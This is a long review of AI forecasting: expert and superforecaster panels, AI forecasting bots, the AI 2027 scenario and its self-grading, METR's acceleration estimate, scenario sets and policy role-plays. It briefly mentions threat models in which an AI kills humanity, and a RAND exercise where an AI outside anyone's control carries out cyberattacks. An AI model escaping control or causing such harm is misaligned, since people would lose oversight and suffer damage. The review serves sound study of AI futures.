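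Mayland gave just 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait, and that forecast will almost certainly score very well. But it would have badly misled a reader who took it as a forecast of what AI could do by 2027. The median expert gave 20% for 2030, and some of that caution may also have been about the Clay institute's speed. The institute took about seven years to award the prize for the one problem that people had solved. If journals publish the new proofs in 2027, the institute could recognise them in 2029, so the 2030 question could still go either way.

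Mayland's own forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the median. The biggest influence on it was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge whether this was a serious estimate or publicity. The timing was nearly right, although the Navier–Stokes solution came from OpenAI. Mayland suspected that other panellists had not seen the remark. A round in which panellists shared their reasons could have brought it to their attention.

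### AGI and time horizons in the spring of 2026

The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first wave. Participants compared AI's expected effect on society by 2040 with that of earlier technologies, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves.

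The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so a different sample can't explain the change, as it might explain some of the change between surveys of AI researchers. The change was small given what had happened in those nine months. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and nearly as many of the rest moved down as up.

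LEAP also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that this would happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047.

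The year 2050 applies only if the panel agrees this century, and there is a 20% chance that it does not. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The wave's other main subject was the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures it for software tasks. At the start of the survey, the best published time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

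On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. Most of the growth that panellists had expected by December seemed to have happened in under three weeks. But Anthropic had announced the model in April, so part of the panellists' error was about the state of AI at the time, which METR had not yet measured.

The experts' longer forecast was also hard to reconcile with their shorter one. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the time horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030. The superforecasters' date of 2028 was more consistent with their own short-term forecast. Some experts may have had a reason to expect a slowdown, but others probably answered the two questions without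 checking one against the other.

### Forecasts that depend on how fast AI improves

In the next two waves, panellists made forecasts conditional on AI progress. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they made separate forecasts for a world in which AI had progressed slowly by 2030 and one in which it had progressed rapidly. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one.

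The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, applied this method to possible benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 85 years by 2100 if AI progress was slow and 95 if it was rapid. In both waves, people who disagree about the pace of AI can still compare their views of its consequences, whereas an ordinary forecast would combine their views on both.

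Faster AI does not necessarily cause the difference between the two answers. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) uses an election to explain the problem. If a party tends to win when the economy is already weak, its victory will predict a weak economy without causing it. Similarly, a war over Taiwan could slow AI by cutting off chip supplies and also make a catastrophe more likely. The slow world would then look more dangerous for reasons unrelated to AI's speed.

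These waves also showed how much a question's outcome depends on its exact resolution rule. Panellists gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the ninth wave closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for foreign nationals. The question stayed open because Anthropic had already released the models.

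### A question about the panel itself

Critics found a more serious problem with one of the first LEAP questions. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI and asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The institute reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of panelists.

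Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake. titotal, a pseudonymous writer there, worked out why it matters. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also believes that if progress is rapid, 90% of the panel will say so, and if it isn't, 20% will say so anyway. The share of the panel that the expert should expect to choose "rapid" is

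0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

So a person who believes rapid progress has a 23% chance should answer 36%. Under the same assumptions, someone who answers 23% believes the chance is only about 4%.

The best answer also depends on the scoring. The institute uses squared error, which makes the average of 36% the best answer. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, especially one that took more than three pages to describe the three scenarios. At least one superforecaster admitted to having given the probability of rapid progress instead. The results therefore mix answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

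The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction and revised both its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, defended the form of the question, arguing that people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so the institute can score only forecasts of the panel's verdict. He added that the error did not affect the report's five main findings.

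Both points are reasonable, and the questions about electricity, work and benchmarks don't have this flaw. But only a handful of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress as a whole, and this was the one most likely to interest a general reader. titotal suggests asking for the panellist's own probability first, then adding a question about the panel that can be scored.

Bouchard also objected that the question offered nothing slower than the slow scenario, which already included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard put the chance of that scenario's abilities arriving by 2030 below 0.1%, which looks much too low after the robot demonstrations of 2026. The objection to the design is still valid, because anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario had to choose it anyway.

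The AGI question of 2026 also resolves by the panel's opinion, but it is clearer because it asks for the probability of a single event, that more than half the panel will agree. The institute's summary presents the answers as forecasts of when AGI "will occur", but a panel could plausibly remain split for years after a system meets the definition, given the arguments in September 2026 over whether AGI had already arrived. LEAP is also a three-year project, so somebody would have to keep the panel going, or assemble a new one, to settle a question that may stay open until 2100.

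### AI systems against professional forecasters

AI systems were also learning to forecast while these panels were under way. Metaculus has run a series of contests between automated forecasters, or *bots*, and professionals it chooses for their record on the site. A typical bot uses a language model to search the news and forecast the question several times, then submits a combined probability. The questions cover subjects such as elections, fuel prices and company filings, and most resolve within weeks or months.

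Metaculus compares a team of ten bots with a team of ten professionals. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to the actual outcome ÷ probability the professionals gave to it).

A negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for each season. The last column converts that average into how much more probability the professionals typically gave to the actual outcome.

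| Season | Bots' average score | Professionals' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

An advantage of 0.3% is like giving a 60.2% probability to an event that the bots put at 60%. Neither of the 2026 results is statistically significant, so the professionals may not have been better. The spring contest also favored the professionals, who had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments, while the bots had 90 minutes.

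Individual professionals kept more of a lead, and in the summer four of the ten beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, which suggests that the choice of bots also mattered a great deal. Adding more than 260 members would barely help a panel of equally good experts, but it hurt the bot team because most of the additions were weak.

Results from open contests need similar care, because a bot's rank depends on which competitors are counted. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Metaculus Cup, but also 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions. The paper would be a limited guide on its own, and the stronger bots have done better since. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, found a bot in first place and five in the top ten in August, and AI systems took the top two places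 when the summer contest ended.

### The dispute over parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs its own comparison, ForecastBench. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. Such questions are harder for AI systems than questions about economic or weather-like data series, because they often concern one-off events.

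The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that language models have matched superforecasters. It reports that the models have not done so in the company's work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites the large margins by which professional forecasters beat the models on Metaculus, but those results date from 2024 and 2025.

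*The copier line* raises a better objection, that AI systems could score well on questions from prediction platforms by staying close to the current market price, which they can see and which already combines many people's judgements. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it. Staying close to the price would be little use for questions about AGI that have no market, or where the price reflects a handful of casual bets.

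### Who should sit on a panel

The 2026 results weaken the case for recruiting superforecasters just to get good probabilities on short-term questions, because an AI system can now produce them within minutes and repeat the forecasts every week. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a public dashboard on which several AI models forecast catastrophic risks weekly. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes this as a supplement to human panels.

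The case for replacing a panel with AI systems is weaker when the panel's subject is AI itself. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one in September. Some specialists Alexander consulted doubt that there is a systematic problem. But language models learn from human writing, including that of people who expected slower progress, so they may well make the same error, and adding them to a panel would then do little to correct it.

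About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, the kind asked in LEAP's ninth wave, than on ordinary ones. The specialists thought AI had improved but was still behind the top superforecasters.

Human experts can contribute information that a model cannot easily find, such as unpublished results or a sense of which benchmark AI systems will soon beat. They are also needed to write useful questions, and LEAP's questions about AGI can't resolve without a panel's vote. Superforecasters are useful for reading the rules closely, as Mayland did with the Clay institute's two-year wait. LEAP already publishes separate forecasts for experts, superforecasters and the public, and an organiser could add AI systems as another group. Combining all the groups into one median would hide differences that later scoring might explain.

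## Written scenarios and role-play exercises

A panellist can give conflicting dates for two milestones, as some LEAP experts did with time horizons. People who write a dated scenario are more likely to notice such conflicts, because each event has to follow from the ones before it. But readers have to work out how much of the story the writers believe.

### How a small team wrote AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its authors include the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, who the group says ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting contest. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over the company's programming in early 2027 and then its research. By the end of that year, OpenBrain has AI far beyond human ability. In one ending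 the AI kills humanity, and in the other OpenBrain slows down and people keep control of the AI.

The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played governments, companies and AI systems and reacted to each other's moves. More than 100 people commented on drafts. The team also published separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, the speed of progress after AI automates research, AI's goals, and security. Co-author Scott Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many readers missed these supplements, which contain the research behind the story.

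In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo compares writing the scenario to American military exercises about Taiwan and argues that telling the whole story raises questions the writers would otherwise have missed. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, got many things wrong but anticipated $100 million training runs, export controls on AI chips and models that reason step by step.

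### Whose views the story expresses

Five authors decided which of the commenters' objections to accept, with no rule for combining everyone's views. The exercises brought in more people but started from the team's assumptions about how fast AI would improve. This made the exercises better evidence of how a government might react to powerful AI than of when it would have to.

The *AI 2027* scenario moves faster than its authors' average view. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that other members had later ones, so readers should treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. The authors kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year. Someone can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still expect AGI to arrive later. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI 2027* said that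 almost nobody connected with the project expected events to move as fast as they do in the story.

The authors' opinions had also grown more alike. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between 2021 and April 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2029 to 2028 and Lifland's from 2060 to 2031. Lifland attributes some of the change to evidence, such as surprisingly good benchmark scores in 2022, but says a move from 2038 to 2035 in 2024 was at least partly due to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Delphi organisers keep their panels anonymous to reduce this kind of influence.

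### From a trend to a date

"AI 2027", a scenario published in 2025, used two models to forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder. One extrapolated the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The other estimated when AI would do very well on a benchmark of research tasks, then added time for the gaps between those tasks and real work. The models gave median dates of 2027 and 2028. Co-author Eli Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for errors in the models.

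Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simpler method. They wanted to date the arrival of an *automated coder*, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method starts from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the authors assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

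months to go = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The ratio is 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date moves if one estimate changes.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
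| Target uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

The target uplift is hard to know in advance, but it barely matters. This is an advantage over time horizons, since nobody can say how long a task an automated coder must be able to complete. Present uplift matters a great deal, and measurements of it differ. Anthropic's staff estimated an average uplift of 4 in a survey, while a METR study of programmers found between 1.04 and 1.2. Staff may overrate tools they like, and METR thought its own figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

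The authors also projected the date from the leading company's revenue. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo found it striking that the projections from uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date. But the same person chose the inputs for all three, and Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland's opinion when choosing the doubling time. The authors admit that they may have leaned towards numbers that confirmed their existing views. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

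### Later dates, then earlier ones

The authors' medians moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The table combines figures from several of their updates, which forecast different milestones.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
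| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 after correcting errors in the 2025 model and learning of a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers. Early results from a new model prompted the move to 2035. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. Newspapers overstated the shift, partly because they compared Kokotajlo's earlier most likely year with a later median.

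AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that three months of new evidence led both authors to move their forecasts for the automated coder more than a year earlier. The August forecasts were slightly earlier still, but they and all later forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as technically possible. Previous forecasts had not assumed this consistently, so the new assumption may explain a small part of the change.

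The medians also don't show how unsure the authors were. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance only by October 2070. Kokotajlo's 90% date was April 2030, four decades earlier, although the two had worked on the same models for over a year.

### Marking the predictions

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked its own scenario against events. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning that they were keeping pace.

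| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-year | 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion by June | Reached by October |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | At most two months ahead |
| Assistants that use a computer fail to catch on widely | Correct |
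| Coding agents begin to work more like employees | Mostly correct |

Overall, events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario has AI automating programming around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, 21 months becomes 32, which points to the end of 2027. The authors put the date later, in mid-2028, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

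The grade depends on how the authors combined the scores. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The time-horizon result depends on which curve counts as the prediction. AI progressed at 66% of the pace shown on the authors' published graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in a central run of their 2025 model.

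Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, objected that AI had sped up research only 17% as much as predicted, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the 65%. This is a strong objection, because the rest of the story depends on AI speeding up research. Lifland and colleagues attribute the shortfall to having overestimated how much AI was already helping when they published.

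In August 2026 the authors raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. They had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two grades aren't fully comparable. They judged the section on coding automation in early 2026 very accurate. The next section, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects, and leading American companies had not reached the level of security described. The largest error was in a survey measure of public attention to AI, which had not risen.

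Nobody outside the team has published as complete a grading of the predictions. The team deserves credit for listing its misses, but it also decided which predictions to count and how to score the vague ones.

### Five months ahead of the story

In November 2026 the authors concluded that AI was speeding up progress more than they had predicted. Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment.

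METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. This matches the estimate by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They calculated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

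The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, while the 1.7 figure is for all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power. If better software accounts for half of progress, the scenario's figure amounts to an overall speed-up of about 1.45, which is lower than 1.7.

The result depends on which companies are included. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that too, its contribution would be about 1.3, and the scenario would be ahead of events instead of behind them. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The scenario is about a leading company, so the Anthropic figure is arguably the fairer comparison, but it is weak evidence for a lead of five months.

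The public evidence is even more limited because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and said that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

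All the authors now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They meant AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

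Most of their simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027, but only after they discarded every simulated run in which AI's contribution in November 2026 was not about 1.7. Before METR's report, their most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a contribution that large. The simple extrapolations are probably a better guide, because the February date comes from unusual runs of a model whose failure the forecasters were still trying to explain.

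Other commentators also moved their dates earlier, though not always as far. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded, but called this a naive extrapolation. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz thought that some people were overreacting to METR's report and should have changed their forecasts months earlier.

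### Does detail make a story too convincing?

Adding an event to a scenario makes the scenario less likely, but can make it seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this at a forecasting conference in 1982. They asked some participants how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year, and asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although any future with both events includes a break in relations.

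Suppose a reader of *AI 2027* gives the following probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

- AI automates programming by the spring of 2027: 30%
- AI automates AI research within six months: 50%
- Superintelligence follows by the end of the year: 50%
- China has stolen a leading American model along the way: 40%
- The AI has the particular goals that the authors describe: 10%

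The joint probability of the first three steps is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5%, and that of all five is 0.3%. A reader who gives the full story a 20% chance because they find it plausible has made the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman described.

Superintelligence could arrive in 2027 without the theft or those particular goals, so the 0.3% is not an argument against the story's main claim. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the authors gave their best guesses on the main points and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely, such as the AI's goals.

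Critics can also make the opposite mistake by multiplying probabilities as if the steps were unrelated. If AI research can be automated only after programming, the reader above gives it a 15% chance of being automated on schedule. That 15% already accounts for the difficulty of automating programming, so multiplying it by the 30% for programming, which gives 4.5%, would count that difficulty twice.

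A better defence of detail is that people can check a detailed scenario item by item, as graders did. Someone who predicts only "AGI around 2030" can't learn much from the events of 2026. *AI 2027* was detailed enough to show that revenue was on track and China's response was not, so its forecasts could be changed accordingly.

This defence is limited because the predictions that have come due mostly extend trends that were visible in 2025, whereas the disputed ones concern what happens after AI automates research. The authors' method of adjusting the pace also means that almost any delay can be made to fit the story, since events at 60% of the speed still count as the same story. They distinguish a slower version of events from a different direction, but they haven't set a rule for telling the two apart.

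### Sets of scenarios without probabilities

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote a set of scenarios instead of a single story. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* explains how its team did this between August 2024 and April 2025:

1. They listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. These included whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether a binding international agreement exists.
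2. They treated each factor as true or false, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible futures.
3. They looked at pairs and triplets of factors and removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy.
4. They grouped the rest into about ten storylines and wrote each one year by year.
5. They asked 20 experts for comments and revised the drafts.

The finished set has five families of scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid take-off. The team had assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in open conflict, but some experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so the team wrote both endings.

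The team decided against giving each scenario a probability because they wanted policymakers to think about every possibility. This avoids false precision, but it gives officials no reason to spend more on preparing for one future than for another. The team also chose scenarios partly for their policy relevance, not only for their likelihood. For example, they left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, although they did not think such futures unlikely. A reader who judges the risk by counting scenarios will therefore overestimate it.

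The set is also less independent of *AI 2027* than it looks. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts, and the team used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as a guide to the largest training runs. The centre excluded people directly affiliated with industry to avoid commercial influence, but this also excluded those who knew most about unreleased models.

### Playing out the decisions

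In a role-play, the participants decide what happens next, so no single author controls the story. Shahar Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024) reviews methods ranging from novels to expert surveys and describes workshops, scenarios and role-plays as perhaps the most promising. Avin objects that fiction writers need to entertain, which favours extremes, and that nobody holds them to account for misleading readers. Surveys record experts' opinions but not their reasons, whereas players in a role-play have to explain their choices to people whose interests conflict with theirs.

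Avin's review led to Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. In each round the teams choose policies and research projects and negotiate, while facilitators work out the consequences. After 43 games over four years, the facilitators reported that races between teams tended to make the world less stable and that good outcomes usually needed cooperation between rivals. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Theft of AI technology and sudden crises could quickly change the course of a game.

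Each of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises concentrates on a single crisis. Participants play senior American officials who must advise the president with incomplete information. Afterwards, they discuss what the government could do now to prepare. In one scenario, AI systems carry out cyberattacks that cause physical damage. The right response depended heavily on whether a hostile state, a criminal group or an AI outside anyone's control was responsible, and the players couldn't quickly find out. They saw a need for better ways to trace such attacks and for plans made in advance.

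Such findings are useful to a government even if nobody can estimate how likely the crisis is. They are weak evidence of what real leaders would do, because players risk nothing and know that the game will end in a few hours. Designers also build their own beliefs into the games. If the rules make research faster for teams that take safety risks, races will be dangerous in nearly every game. Because the designers usually decide how fast AI can improve, role-plays provide almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive.

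## How the forecasts compare with what happened

The AI Futures Project graded a single scenario, *AI 2027*, which shows how one team's predictions fared. Researchers have to score many forecasts together to learn whether some forecasters or methods are more reliable than others. Few have done this for AI, and the best-known attempt contains a mistake that people still repeat.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

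In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had compiled it from a literature search. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year with a 50% chance in a probability forecast, and the median member's date for a group of experts. When people had predicted only superintelligence, or something short of human-level AI, he used their dates unchanged because the two kinds of prediction were about equally common. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which can mean either a range or a deadline.

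The predicted dates varied widely, and experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Predictions that AI was 16 to 25 years away were especially common, making up 21 of the 62 (34%) that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert and 13 of the other 33 (39%). A cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important but late enough that nobody will check the prediction during that researcher's career. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so Armstrong and Sotala rejected another theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death.

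Armstrong and Sotala also examined 15 predictions that had already failed. The failed predictions looked about as far ahead as the rest, and the two researchers suspected that newer predictions had the same faults. This is weak evidence against any particular date. A forecast of twenty years was wrong in 1970, but the same forecast in 2005 pointed to 2025, and by September 2026 the heads of some technology companies were saying that AGI had arrived. If people in every decade forecast twenty years, some of them will eventually be right without any special knowledge.

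### The misread column

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* attributes the most quoted finding from this work, that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that marked predictions based on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's trust in experts. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, had made more than one prediction and so appeared in both the "expert" and "non-expert" groups.

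Armstrong later compared the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups look different in the corrected data, which are very sparse. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to make a career of it, so the AGI researchers' early dates may reflect who enters the field. The table doesn't show which group is more accurate, so it gives no reason to trust experts or to dismiss them. Sarma and colleagues restated the original finding in 2026 without mentioning the correction.

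Armstrong and Sotala had a better argument that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task often and soon find out whether they were right, and someone predicting the arrival of AGI can do neither. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known predictions individually. One was the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped that a small group could make a significant advance in a single summer.

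### Lessons from other technologies

There are more past forecasts to check for other technologies, but they are hard to learn from. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead. Many were too vague to score, and the facts needed to score others were hard to find. Forecasters had seldom said how confident they were. There was also usually no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, so a good score might only mean that the questions were easy.

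Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine characteristics of forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Forecasts from experts were the most likely to describe something that eventually happened. They conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

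RAND's 1964 panel on automation fits this description, since most of what it predicted happened, but decades late. However, experts can improve their record of predicting whether something will happen by choosing safe topics. The same study found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal review by Muehlhauser, suggests instead that futurists are good at judging what will be feasible but often expect it too soon.

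Computing has been easier to forecast than most fields. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) checked 1967 forecasts of innovations. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to a trend that forecasters could extend, since these technologies were already becoming steadily more powerful and cheaper in 1967.

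That may also explain why RAND's experts were so wrong about thinking machines in the same decade. They could see computers getting faster, but nobody had measured progress towards machine intelligence, and they could infer little about it from the gains in speed.

### Four years of questions on Metaculus

Benchmarks now give AI forecasters rough trends to work from. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on the forecasting site Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scores the forecasts on the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

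Overall, the forecasts were neither too fast nor too slow, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. AI improved on benchmarks faster than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than they expected. Forecasts of economic measures, such as technology companies' share prices, were roughly unbiased.

Some of these measures have little to do with AI, so they are weak evidence that AI's abilities have advanced faster than its effects on the world. Several questions about computing power concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on when conference deadlines fall.

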